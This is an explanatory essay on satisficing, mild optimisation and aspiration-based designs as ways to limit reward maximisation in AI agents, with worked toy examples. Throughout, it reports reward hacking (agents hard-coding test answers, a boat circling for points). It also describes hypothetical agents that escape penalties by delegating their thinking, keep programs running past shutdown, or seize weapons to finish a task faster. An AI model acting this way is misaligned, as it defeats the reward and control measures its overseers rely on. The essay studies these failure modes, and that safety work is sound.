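# Satisficing agents: can the strength of reward maximisation be controlled?

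## What would it mean for an agent to maximise less?

A satisficing agent accepts an option once it is good enough, instead of holding out for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms choose. AI safety researchers later took it up because an AI system that maximises a numerical score also exploits any errors in the score, and a system that maximised less strongly might do less damage. Most designs based on this idea include a *strength parameter*, a number such as a threshold, a target or the weight on a penalty, which is meant to set how strongly the system maximises. Including such a parameter in a formula does not guarantee that it will control the agent's behaviour in a way that a designer can rely on.

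### Rewards, and what goes wrong with them

An *agent* is anything that perceives and acts. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes it as a mapping from everything perceived so far to the next action, which doesn't require the agent to reason or think. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its actions. A policy may involve chance, such as "turn left with 70% probability". In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, the agent also receives a number after each action, called the *reward*. The total reward over one run, or episode, is the *return*.

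The same policy can bring different returns on different occasions, so researchers usually judge it by its *expected* return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An action that gives a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected reward of 5. A *maximiser* always picks the option with the highest expected reward (or expected utility, where the designer scores whole outcomes instead of single steps). The average is based on the agent's own beliefs, so a maximiser can be badly wrong about the world and still be a maximiser.

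Designers can seldom write down what they care about, the *true reward*, as a number. They instead give the agent a *proxy reward*, something measurable that usually goes along with the true reward. For current language models, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automated tests stands in for working code, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy in a way that does badly on the true reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and switches off its vision so that it finds none.

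The best-known real case is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players did.

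DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for targets had made going in circles the optimal policy. This was therefore not a failure of learning. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that a wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Ten years later the exploits are more elaborate. According to Rogero, AI agents now hard-code the answers to the automated tests that check their work, or attack the tests themselves, and nobody has a remedy that keeps working as the models improve.

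One response to an imperfect proxy is to repair it, and another is to have the agent maximise it less. The boat example shows why the second might be harder than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had asked only for the average human score. The agent could have reached it by racing, or by circling the lagoon for a somewhat shorter time.

### Simon's stopping rule

Satisficing began as a theory about people. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon complained that economists credited people with impossible abilities: listing every option, assigning a value to every outcome, and doing the arithmetic to compare them all. He saw no evidence that people do such calculations when a choice is complex. The word "satisfice" came into use with a second paper in 1956.

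Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above that as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The obvious objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon's first reply is that the seller may never have both offers at once. Buyers come one after another, and he has to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. So he sets an *aspiration level*, the least he will accept, and sells to the first buyer who meets it.

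Satisficing is a rule for ending a search, and it saves a great deal of work. Simon tried something similar on two chess positions. Looking eight moves ahead for each player gives about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a good move instead of the best one.

Simon pointed out that this rule does not always determine which option is chosen. In the house example, the order of the offers determines which one the seller takes. In chess, nothing outside the player fixes the order in which he considers his moves, so if several are satisfactory, the theory does not predict which he will play. Much of the AI safety literature has dropped the search and kept only the threshold. In that usage, a *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option whose expected reward or utility reaches a set level. This definition does not specify which acceptable option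 the agent takes, so it allows the agent to choose an exploit that meets the threshold.

An agent that uses a threshold can also be maximising. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for each day of the sale, which equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and choosing optimally afterwards. Suppose that each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $10,000 or $20,000, and that the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. He can expect $15,000 on the last day, so on the day before he should refuse anything less. With two days left, he can expect $17,500, because half the time he gets $20,000 at once and half the time he waits for an average of $15,000. His correct threshold one day earlier is therefore $17,500. A seller who follows this schedule looks like a satisficer to an observer, but he is maximising the expected sale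 price.

Simon did not think real sellers do this, since the calculation requires nearly complete knowledge of future offers. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), contrasts his rule with that of the economist George Stigler, in which a used-car buyer searches until the cost of one more look equals the expected gain from it. A satisficer needs an aspiration level instead of these two figures. Simon drew on findings from psychology that aspiration levels rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. He allowed that in the long run this adjustment might even amount to optimal choice, with the costs of search included. That possibility is welcome in a theory of human behaviour, but much less so to someone who wants the threshold to restrain an AI system.

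Economists and psychologists have mostly argued about whether satisficing leaves the chooser worse off. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of this work and finds two traditions with little contact between them. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, but it can do better than elaborate optimisation when nobody can list what might happen. A designer who cannot list the ways in which a proxy might fail seems to be in the second position, which gives the safety proposals some support. The parallel is limited, though, because the safety proposals concern an agent that could find the highest-scoring action, whereas an early remark of Simon's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, describes people who satisfice "because they have not the wits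 to maximize".

### Why limited resources are not enough

An agent may also fall short of the best because it runs out of time or memory, and people easily confuse this with satisficing. Russell and Subramanian formalised the best an agent can do within such limits as *bounded optimality*. For a given machine and environment, let *L* be the set of all programs that the machine can run, and let *V*(*l*) be the value that program *l* achieves in that environment. The bounded-optimal program is the one in *L* with the largest *V*(*l*).

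Bounded optimality has a practical motive. A chess program that is rational in principle will return the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A bounded-optimal program plays the best chess that its hardware and time limit allow. This moves the maximising from the choice of an action to the choice of a program, without making it any weaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists see all of bounded rationality this way, holding that agents with limited resources are still utility maximisers once the theorist includes their constraints.

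The difference is large for safety because a bounded-optimal agent leaves an exploit alone only if it lacks the resources to find it or carry it out. A faster processor removes that protection, even if the agent's goals stay the same. The upgrade gives a satisficer with a fixed threshold no more reason to look for the exploit, although the agent may still stumble on it.

### One pink car

Safety researchers want an alternative to maximisation, which has had many names, including "soft optimization" and "good-not-great optimization". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment, settled on "mild optimization". *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of an advanced AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints one car pink and stops. It does not go on to fill galaxies with pink cars or keep working to improve the twentieth decimal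 place of its score.

Maximising less is different from having a *low impact*, which means changing little in the world besides what the task requires. Designers can try for low impact by penalising side effects, but an agent may then work as hard as it can to drive the penalty to zero, and the penalty is another flawed proxy. Amodei and colleagues give the example of the simplest penalty, which measures the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state. An agent that minimises this distance will resist change from any source, including natural events and other people's actions. In the pink-car case, Yudkowsky wants both properties, so that the agent gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to lower it further. An agent that tries less hard to minimise the penalty is also less likely to exploit its flaws. He advised designers to make every other part of the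 system as sound as they can and to treat mildness as a backup rather than a substitute for that work.

Yudkowsky used the word "other-izer" for an undiscovered decision rule that would suit agents with limited resources better than maximising or satisficing. The rule should be practical and have "a (stable) mildness parameter", which the Arbital entry calls θ. The entry's one hint about stability is that when a θ-mild agent builds another agent to do the job, this can count as mild behaviour only if the second agent is also θ-mild. The entry doesn't define θ or give it a unit.

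### Three tests for a strength parameter

Yudkowsky's request comes apart into three demands, and a strength parameter can meet one of them while failing the others.

1. *Direction.* Turning the parameter up makes the agent maximise harder, and turning it down makes the agent maximise less.
2. *Calibration.* A designer can work out what a setting will do before running the agent, and the setting means the same thing in a different environment.
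3. *Persistence.* The agent does not undo the setting, whether by changing itself or by handing the work to another agent that lacks it.

An oven dial numbered from 1 to 10 passes the first test if 7 is hotter than 4. It fails the second because 7 can be a different temperature in another oven. A dial marked in degrees passes both. The third test isn't needed for ovens because they don't turn their own dials.

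The direction test needs a measure of how hard the agent is maximising. The natural measure is expected proxy reward, because that is the quantity the agent maximises. However, turning up the dial can steadily raise expected proxy reward while true reward, the outcome people care about, first improves and then gets much worse.

The acceptance price set by Simon's house seller can be tested for direction, calibration and persistence. If he raises it from $15,000 to $18,000, any sale he makes will be at $18,000 or more, and he will probably wait longer for it, so the price passes on direction. It does poorly on calibration because how long he waits, and whether he sells at all, depends on offers he cannot foresee, and the same price means something different in another town. It fails on persistence because, by Simon's own account, the seller revises his aspiration level as he goes along. This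 is not a criticism of Simon, who was describing people rather than trying to restrain them.

### Ten actions

A small invented example lets us compare designs on the same numbers. An agent chooses once from ten actions. Nine are honest, meaning that the proxy measures them correctly, and the tenth is an exploit. In the boat race, the honest actions would be nine ways of finishing the course, from sluggish to excellent, and the exploit would be circling in the lagoon.

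| Action | Proxy reward | True reward | Base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest actions 1 to 9 | 1, 2, 3, … 9 | same as proxy | 0.11 each |
| Exploit | 20 | −10 | 0.01 |

The last column is the *base distribution*, which is how often a fairly safe source of behaviour, such as a human or an AI model before any tuning, would take each action. Here the source chooses the exploit one time in a hundred.

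An agent that copies the base distribution earns an average true reward of 0.11 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) + 0.01 × (−10) = 4.95 − 0.10 = 4.85. Its average proxy reward is only slightly higher, at 5.15. A maximiser takes the exploit every time because it has the highest proxy reward, 20, but its true reward is −10. The best available action, honest action 9, would have earned a true reward of 9.

Because the proxy is wrong about the exploit alone, and wrong by 30 points, one equation covers every possible policy. If *p* is the probability that the policy takes the exploit, then

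expected true reward = expected proxy reward − 30*p*.

The base distribution has *p* = 0.01 and a gap of 0.3, while the maximiser has *p* = 1 and a gap of 30. A good design must keep *p* small while moving the remaining probability towards the better honest actions. It can tolerate some probability on the exploit, because a policy that otherwise always takes action 9 earns 9 − 19*p*, which stays above the base distribution's 4.85 as long as *p* is below about 0.22.

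The example also shows that limited resources give little protection. Suppose a maximiser has time to evaluate only nine of the ten actions and happens to miss the exploit. It takes action 9 and earns 9, the best result possible. If it had time to evaluate one more action, it would find the exploit, take it and earn −10.

The main designs limit maximisation in different ways. A threshold accepts any action that scores high enough, and a target return sets the amount of reward the agent should aim for. A quantiliser draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base distribution. A KL penalty subtracts from the agent's objective as its policy moves away from that distribution. For each design, the direction test measures how the expected proxy reward changes as the parameter moves. To test calibration, one can keep the parameter fixed and change the table, either by raising the exploit's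 score from 20 to 200 or by making it five times as common in the base distribution, and then check whether the old setting still works. The table cannot test persistence, because none of the ten actions alters the agent. Testing persistence would require an eleventh action, such as building a maximiser and letting it choose.

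## Does a "good enough" threshold, or a limit on effort, make an agent stop?

AI safety writers apply the word "satisficing" to three different rules. A *utility cap* is a utility function that stops rising once the outcome is good enough. An *expected-utility threshold* lets the agent choose any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. A *search threshold* makes the agent take the first acceptable option it finds, as Simon's house seller did. Only the search threshold makes the agent stop anything, although all three rules contain a number that looks like a limit on effort. That threshold ends the agent's search for options but does not stop the plan the agent then carries out.

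### A cap on utility

Suppose the AI that has to paint one car pink gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Further pink cars then add no utility. But the agent can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and its expected utility is its probability of success. As Arbital points out, it therefore ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance. The agent is still a maximiser, and it might paint a great many cars to make success more likely.

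According to the same entry, such an agent would use up all the energy in the universe if every plan had a slightly better alternative that used one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. Real tasks may not meet that condition. If one did, the cap would not help, because this utility function does not penalise energy use.

An exact target has the same problem. In a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor et al. (2016) imagine an AI told to make only 1000 paperclips. It might use every available resource and trick to make sure that it had made 1000 and that its sensors weren't faulty.

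A cap can also favour reward hacking, because cheating is sometimes more reliable than honest work. Suppose honest programming passes a set of automated tests 95% of the time, while hard-coding the answers passes them every time. An agent with a utility of 1 for passing and 0 for failing will hard-code the answers.

### A threshold on expected utility

Letting the agent settle for a probability of success below 1 allows it to stop early but doesn't require it to. In Arbital's version, the AI may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It can paint one car, check it once and stop, but it may also do something extreme, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success is above 0.95 too.

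The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a rule of this kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and acknowledged its flaw. Taylor et al. illustrate the flaw with an order for at least 1,234,567 paperclips and a required success probability of 99.9%. The first strategy a clever system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that strategy may well meet the requirement.

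The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reserved the word "satisficer" for agents with an expected-utility threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) is mainly about whether such agents would stay limited. It gives the example of an agent that values each paperclip equally, has a target of 9, and is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A reader of the post used formulas to compare this agent with one whose utility is capped. If *U* is the number of paperclips and E is the expected value, Armstrong's agent in effect cares about min(E[*U*], 9), while a capped agent cares about E[min(*U*, 9)]. The formulas differ only in whether the limit of 9 is applied after averaging or before it, but the two agents treat a small chance of making a very large number of paperclips very differently.

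| Plan | Expected paperclips | Value with a threshold: min(E[*U*], 9) | Value with a cap: E[min(*U*, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 paperclips with 90% probability | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The agent with the threshold is indifferent among all three plans, including a lottery ticket that will almost certainly produce nothing. The capped agent rejects the ticket, but it also rejects the 90% plan and will keep working to remove the last bit of doubt. Arbital's rule avoids both faults by applying a threshold to a utility that is already capped. An agent following this rule rejects the lottery ticket and accepts a plan that is very likely, but not certain, to work. However, it still accepts extreme plans.

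Another reader suggested requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold once the AI had reached it. The reply was that the AI could then blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the threshold. It would receive no further information, so its expected utility could never fall.

### How the agent breaks ties

An agent with an expected-utility threshold treats all plans above the threshold as equally good, whereas a maximiser seldom finds two plans exactly equal. The threshold agent's behaviour therefore depends mostly on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

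In the ten-action example, four actions meet a threshold of 7: honest actions 7, 8 and 9, and the exploit, which has a proxy reward of 20 and a true reward of −10.

| How the agent chooses among the four | Chance of the exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | 100% | −10 |
| Equal chances | 25% | 3.5 |
| In proportion to base probability | 2.9% | 7.5 |
| Lowest acceptable proxy reward | 0% | 7 |

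The 2.9% comes from dividing the exploit's base probability, 0.01, by the total for all four actions, 0.34. So the same threshold can make the exploit certain or impossible, depending on how the agent chooses among acceptable actions. Choosing the lowest acceptable score works well here only because the exploit's score is so high. If the exploit scored 7, this rule would select it, or at least treat it as tied with the honest action.

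An agent that searches with a threshold takes the first acceptable option it finds, as with the offers for Simon's house. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016) models a shopper who chooses this way from a shelf, so a shopkeeper can influence the choice by moving an item towards the front. In an AI system, the order in which the planning procedure generates ideas has the same effect. Taylor et al. accept that satisficing would work well if easy strategies came up before extreme ones, but the threshold doesn't guarantee that order. If the agent draws ideas at random from the base distribution and takes the first that scores at least 7, its chance of choosing the exploit is again 2.9%.

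*Defining a limited satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) tries to spell out the expectation that a satisficer will do the minimum and leave the rest of the world alone. One of its conditions is that agents with other goals would gain little by changing the satisficer or trading with it. A reader suggested a simpler definition, in which a satisficer consists of a utility function, a threshold, and the order in which it considers its options. It is "well-behaved" if that order runs from low to high effort and harm. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would then early on consider adjusting the curtains, much later consider launching a satellite to block the sun, and almost certainly stop before it considered destroying the sun.

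This is probably the best version of the idea, but it limits the agent by ranking the acceptable options rather than by setting a threshold. The same reader noted that the agent now has a second optimisation problem, which is to minimise effort and harm among those options. The measure of harm is another proxy that can be wrong. Effort alone is a poor substitute because, as another reader observed, if making ten paperclips takes about as much effort as making ten paperclips and killing everyone, the agent may choose whichever it thinks of first.

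### Turning the threshold up

Suppose the designer has settled on choosing in proportion to base probability. Raising the threshold in the ten-action example then has these effects:

| Threshold | Chance of the exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.15 | 4.85 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 7.23 | 6.70 |
| 7 | 2.9% | 8.35 | 7.47 |
| 8 | 4.3% | 9.00 | 7.70 |
| 9 | 8.3% | 9.92 | 7.42 |
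| 10 | 100% | 20 | −10 |

Expected proxy reward rises at every step, so the threshold passes the direction test. A search in a fixed order passes in a weaker sense, because raising the threshold either leaves the choice unchanged or replaces it with a higher-scoring one. Lowering the threshold may have no effect, because an exploit that comes first in the search order meets every threshold up to 20.

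The results on calibration are mixed. If the exploit's score rises from 20 to 200, the agent with a threshold of 7 still takes it 2.9% of the time, because it checks only whether an action passes, not by how much. This is an advantage over a maximiser, whose incentive to take the exploit would grow with its score. If instead the exploit becomes five times as common in the base distribution, with the honest actions sharing the remaining 95% equally, the agent takes it 13.6% of the time. The designer would need to know how common exploits are to predict this rate.

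The bigger danger is a threshold higher than any honest action can score. No honest action in the example scores 10, so an agent with a threshold of 10 always takes the exploit, even though 10 is half what a maximiser would get. A threshold can also become too high without the designer changing it. If the task gets harder and honest actions 7, 8 and 9 are no longer available, only the exploit meets a threshold of 7. Researchers have put language models in much the same position by giving them impossible tasks.

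A threshold is therefore well calibrated only when the designer knows what honest effort can achieve, which is sometimes the case. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a cloud service whose operator wants at least 99% of requests to finish correctly within a time limit. This target is meaningful outside the algorithm, and an experienced operator knows whether it is realistic.

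### Agents that have to learn what is good enough

The agent in the ten-action example knows every score in advance, but a learning agent has to discover the scores by trying actions. Researchers study this in *bandit problems*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The agent faces several machines, or *arms*, with unknown average payoffs, and pulls one at each step. Its *regret* is how much less it earns in total, on average, than it would by pulling the best arm every time.

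Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analysed a simple rule called *risk-sensitive satisficing*, for arms that pay either 1 or 0. The agent gives each arm *i* the value

*RSᵢ* = *nᵢ* (*Eᵢ* − *R*),

where *nᵢ* is the number of times it has pulled the arm, *Eᵢ* is the arm's average payoff so far and *R* is the threshold. It then pulls the arm with the highest value. In their example, one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven pulls and another has averaged 0.6 over two. With a threshold of 0.7, neither is good enough. The values are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent pulls the second arm, about which it knows less. With a threshold of 0.3, both are good enough. The values are 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent stays with the familiar first arm despite its lower average.

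An agent that follows this rule explores when it is below its threshold and avoids risk when it is above. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) cites foraging studies that found a similar pattern in some animals, which tended to prefer variable food sources when they expected less food than they needed and reliable ones when they expected enough. This is a safety concern because an agent that cannot reach its threshold by ordinary means has a reason to try unusual ones.

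Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that if at least one arm's true payoff rate is above the threshold *R*, the agent will eventually pull only such arms. Each pull changes an arm's value by its true payoff rate minus *R*, on average, so arms below the threshold lose value until the agent abandons them, while arms above it gain value. The guarantee covers only the measured reward, so an exploit counts as a good enough arm.

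Their second result is that regret stays below a fixed bound when *R* is halfway between the payoff rates of the best and second-best arms. Without advance information about the payoffs, regret grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls. The derivation uses some approximations, which they checked by simulation. With two arms that paid out 50.1% and 49.9% of the time, the agent chose the better arm in nearly every run after a million steps.

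When the threshold lies between the best arm and the second best, only one arm is good enough, so an agent that looks for it is optimising and satisfices in name only. The authors make the same point and call such a threshold a type of "cheating", because the agent would not usually know where it lies. In the ten-action example, the exploit is the only action that meets a threshold above 9 and up to 20.

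Later work often defines success differently. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) starts from the observation that finding the best option can take far too long. Its example is a problem with a huge number of arms, whose fixed payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that settles for the first arm it finds within 0.05 of the maximum needs about 20 tries, whether there are a thousand arms or a billion. Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, keeps trying new arms almost indefinitely.

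The comparison multiplies rewards by a discount factor α, just below 1, for each step of delay. As the number of arms grows without limit, the expected discounted regret is 1/(2(1 − α)) for Thompson sampling and at most 1/√(1 − α) for the satisficing version. With α = 0.99, that is 50 for Thompson sampling and at most 10 for satisficing. Satisficing does better here because it gets more reward in the time available, which is a good reason to use it but has little to do with restraint.

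Their *satisficing regret* compares the agent with a benchmark a distance *D* below the best arm:

SRegret = E[ Σ αᵗ (*R*\* − *D* − *Rₜ*) ],

where *R*\* is the best arm's average reward and *Rₜ* is the reward at step *t*. Since the benchmark depends on the best arm, it moves whenever the best arm does. In the ten-action example the highest proxy reward is 20, so *D* would have to be at least 11 before honest action 9 counted as good enough. If the exploit scored 200, *D* would have to be at least 191. A tolerance measured down from the top is therefore badly calibrated for safety, because the top is where the exploits are.

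Feng and colleagues use a fixed threshold *S* instead, and add up only the shortfalls:

Regret_S = Σ max(*S* − *r*(*Aₜ*), 0),

where *r*(*Aₜ*) is the average reward of the arm pulled at step *t*. An arm above the threshold adds nothing, and a surplus at one step cannot make up for a shortfall at another. Their algorithm, SELECT, keeps the expected total below a constant, however long it runs, as long as some arm is above the threshold. But it finds candidates by running an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm for a while and picking an arm at random from those that the algorithm pulled. It then pulls that arm repeatedly and stays with it while a cautious estimate of its average remains above *S*. The regret measure counts an honest 9 and an exploit worth 20 as equally good, and the search is likely to lead towards the exploit.

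### When nothing is good enough

A threshold rule also needs an instruction for when no option passes, and designers have chosen very different ones. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) assumes that the chooser takes the last option considered. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), a manager who has trouble finding a satisfactory option lowers the aspiration level, as Simon described, and also looks at more options. When no option passes, SELECT does about as well at ordinary regret minimisation as the maximising algorithm inside it, so an out-of-reach threshold makes it close to a maximiser.

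Risk-sensitive satisficing does not settle down at all in this case. Shinriki and colleagues explain why by rewriting the rule as an estimate of each arm's payoff. If ρ is the arm's share of all pulls so far, the estimate is

(1 − ρ) × threshold + ρ × observed average.

The threshold acts as the agent's initial estimate for every arm. When the agent stops pulling an arm, ρ shrinks and the estimate drifts back up towards the threshold, even though the agent keeps all its data. Abandoned arms then look promising again, and an agent with an unreachable threshold cycles through them indefinitely.

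In simulations, adjusting the threshold based on the evidence reduced regret. This helps a learner that would otherwise never settle, but lower regret also means the learner is closer to maximising.

### Charging for time

A threshold limits what the agent asks for but leaves effort free. The alternative is to make effort costly. Linda Linsefors suggested in 2019 that an agent should pay for time. Her agent has a bounded utility *U*, which depends on the state of the world at a single moment *T*, and it maximises

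*U*(*T*) − λ*T*.

The agent chooses *T*, how long to spend on the task, and the designer sets λ, the utility subtracted per unit of time. The agent should stop when further work would add less expected utility than the time penalty subtracts, and it will never work for longer than the range of *U* divided by λ. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.01 an hour, the limit is 100 hours. The agent would then spend at most about five minutes raising the chance of a pink car from 0.999 to 0.9999, which deals with the main weakness of the utility cap.

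The penalty does well on calibrating the time limit, because a designer can work out the limit in hours before running the agent. But hours are a poor measure of how hard the agent is maximising. It still searches for the best combination of plan and finishing time, and a larger penalty makes drastic shortcuts more attractive. One reader imagined an AI that needs a widget whose parts would take a few weeks to arrive through normal channels. It could get the widget sooner by seizing nuclear weapons and holding the world to ransom, so that everyone at the factory worked without rest. Raising λ increases the time pressure and gives the agent more reason to do this, so it may shorten the task but increase the damage.

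The agent could also leave another program running after *T*. If it isn't sure whether *T* has arrived, it will act as though it has not, because its actions affect its score only before *T*. Linsefors considered a bonus for being switched off, but she found no good objective definition of "switched off" and relied on human judgement instead.

### Charging for thought

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) proposes penalising an agent for its own computation. An *embedded* agent is part of the world it acts on, so its utility function can refer to the chips it runs on. If thinking lowers its utility, a maximiser should not think for too long, and may settle for a plan that is good but not optimal.

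She illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets, each carrying a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many as they like and cash in the best one for its face value. If the best ticket so far is worth *m*, another ticket will improve on it by (1 − *m*)²/2 on average. When each ticket costs *c*, the player should stop once *m* reaches 1 − √(2*c*). At a cost of 0.02, the player accepts any ticket worth at least 0.8, and at 0.08 any ticket worth at least 0.6. If tickets cost more than 0.5, even the first isn't worth buying. The player is still a maximiser, like a house seller with Simon's calculated price schedule.

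The cost passes the direction test, since more expensive tickets lower the threshold. It does worse on calibration, because the effect of a given cost depends on the range of ticket values. If tickets were worth between 0 and 10 and still cost 0.02, the player would hold out for about 9.4, which is 94% of the maximum instead of 80%.

The same weakness is much more serious in the ten-action example. Here the agent draws actions at random from the base distribution, with a penalty of 0.5 per draw, and is given the frequency of each score. If it has found honest action 7, another draw would improve its score by only 0.46 on average, which is less than the penalty, so it stops. If it has found only action 6, the expected improvement is 0.80, so it draws again. The agent behaves exactly as if it had a threshold of 7, and it takes the exploit 2.9% of the time.

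If the exploit's score is raised to 200, another draw is worth 0.01 × 191 = 1.91 even to an agent that already has honest action 9. That is far more than the draw costs, so the agent keeps drawing until it finds the exploit. The same change did not affect the fixed threshold of 7, but a threshold set by a search cost rises with the reward for cheating. When the exploit scores only 20, a small change in the search cost has a similar effect. At 0.12 per draw, the agent accepts honest action 9 and takes the exploit 8.3% of the time, but at 0.10 it always holds out for the exploit. An agent that did not know high scores existed would stop sooner, so a search cost gives the least protection with the best-informed agents.

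Kinniment acknowledged that a real penalty would probably cover all computation, including what the agent needs to carry out its plan. It would then favour simple plans as well as brief deliberation, and the designer could not control the two separately. Kinniment also noted that an agent might avoid the penalty by having its thinking done elsewhere. Linsefors preferred physical time to computing steps partly for this reason, because time passes wherever the thinking is done.

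Kinniment hoped that even a poor penalty would help prevent the agent from escaping it. Thinking is still penalised before the agent has delegated anything, so the agent may settle for a harmless plan before it thinks of delegating. Once it escapes the penalty, it goes back to full maximisation. A partial escape reduces the penalty on thinking, which makes further escape more likely, and Kinniment warned that this could cause sudden changes in behaviour when a designer adjusts the penalty. The chance that the agent has escaped also grows over time. If it has a 1% chance of escaping at each step, it has a 63% chance of having escaped after 100 steps and a 95% chance after 300.

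## Can an agent be designed to obtain a chosen amount of reward and no more?

A threshold sets a minimum but no maximum, so an agent asked for at least 7 points can still take an exploit worth 20. One way to limit the reward from above as well is to give the agent an *aspiration*, a value or range of values that its expected return should match. An agent with an aspiration of 8 points should get 8 on average, so it has failed if its expected return is 20.

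Most of the research on this idea comes from SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research with about 15 part-time volunteers. The team would ask a climate-managing AI to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of giving it a function of temperature and GDP to maximise. They distinguish such an aspiration from satisficing, which still treats more as better. An aspiration can set both a lower and an upper limit, which suits temperature because it can be too low or too high.

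*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects posts documenting a team's search for agents that do not maximise anything about the world. The team wanted such agents because it thinks nobody can specify human welfare accurately enough for a powerful AI to maximise it safely.

### Setting a fraction of the maximum

The first design, from a two-month internship in 2023, did not set the return directly. It used a number λ between 0 and 1, called the *local relative aspiration*. To see how it works, let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the return the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy. The agent chooses its action at random, with probabilities that satisfy

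E[*Q*(*s*, *a*)] = min *Q*(*s*, *a*) + λ (max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where the minimum and maximum are over the available actions. With λ = 0 the agent takes the worst action, with λ = 1 it takes the best, and with λ = 0.5 it aims for a value halfway between them. If no action has exactly the right value, the agent randomises between the nearest action above and the nearest one below.

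The *Q*-values can come from a small change to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. After each action, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate of *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state and γ is a discount on later rewards. The modified version replaces the maximum with the same interpolation as before:

*r* + γ [min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) + λ (max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′))].

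Another intern proved that these estimates converge for every λ, and that λ = 1 gives back the ordinary maximising agent.

Raising λ never lowers the expected return, because it raises the value that the agent aims for at the last step, and higher values later in an episode raise the earlier ones. So λ passes the direction test. It fails on calibration because it applies to each step, and its effect on the whole episode depends on how the steps combine. In each of the three small problems below, the return is always either 0 or 20.

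| Problem | Expected return | With λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One choice between 0 and 20 | 20λ | 10 |
| Two choices, and both must be the good one | 20λ² | 5 |
| Two choices, and either good one is enough | 20 (1 − (1 − λ)²) | 15 |

The team used a problem of the second kind to show the weakness. The agent reaches the second choice with probability λ and expects a reward of 20λ there, so its overall expected reward is 20λ². A designer who wanted 10 and set λ to 0.5 would get 5 on average. The third kind is more worrying for safety. With ten chances instead of two, an agent at λ = 0.5 expects 19.98 out of 20, so a setting that looks like half effort produces a near-perfect maximiser.

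In bandit problems, where an action affects only the immediate reward, the return is a linear function of λ. This held in experiments with a bandit that the agent played repeatedly. The relationship looked quadratic in a gridworld version of the boat race, and quadratic but noisy in an empty grid that the agent had to cross. A designer could measure the curve for each environment and choose the λ that gives the desired return, but would have to run the agent first.

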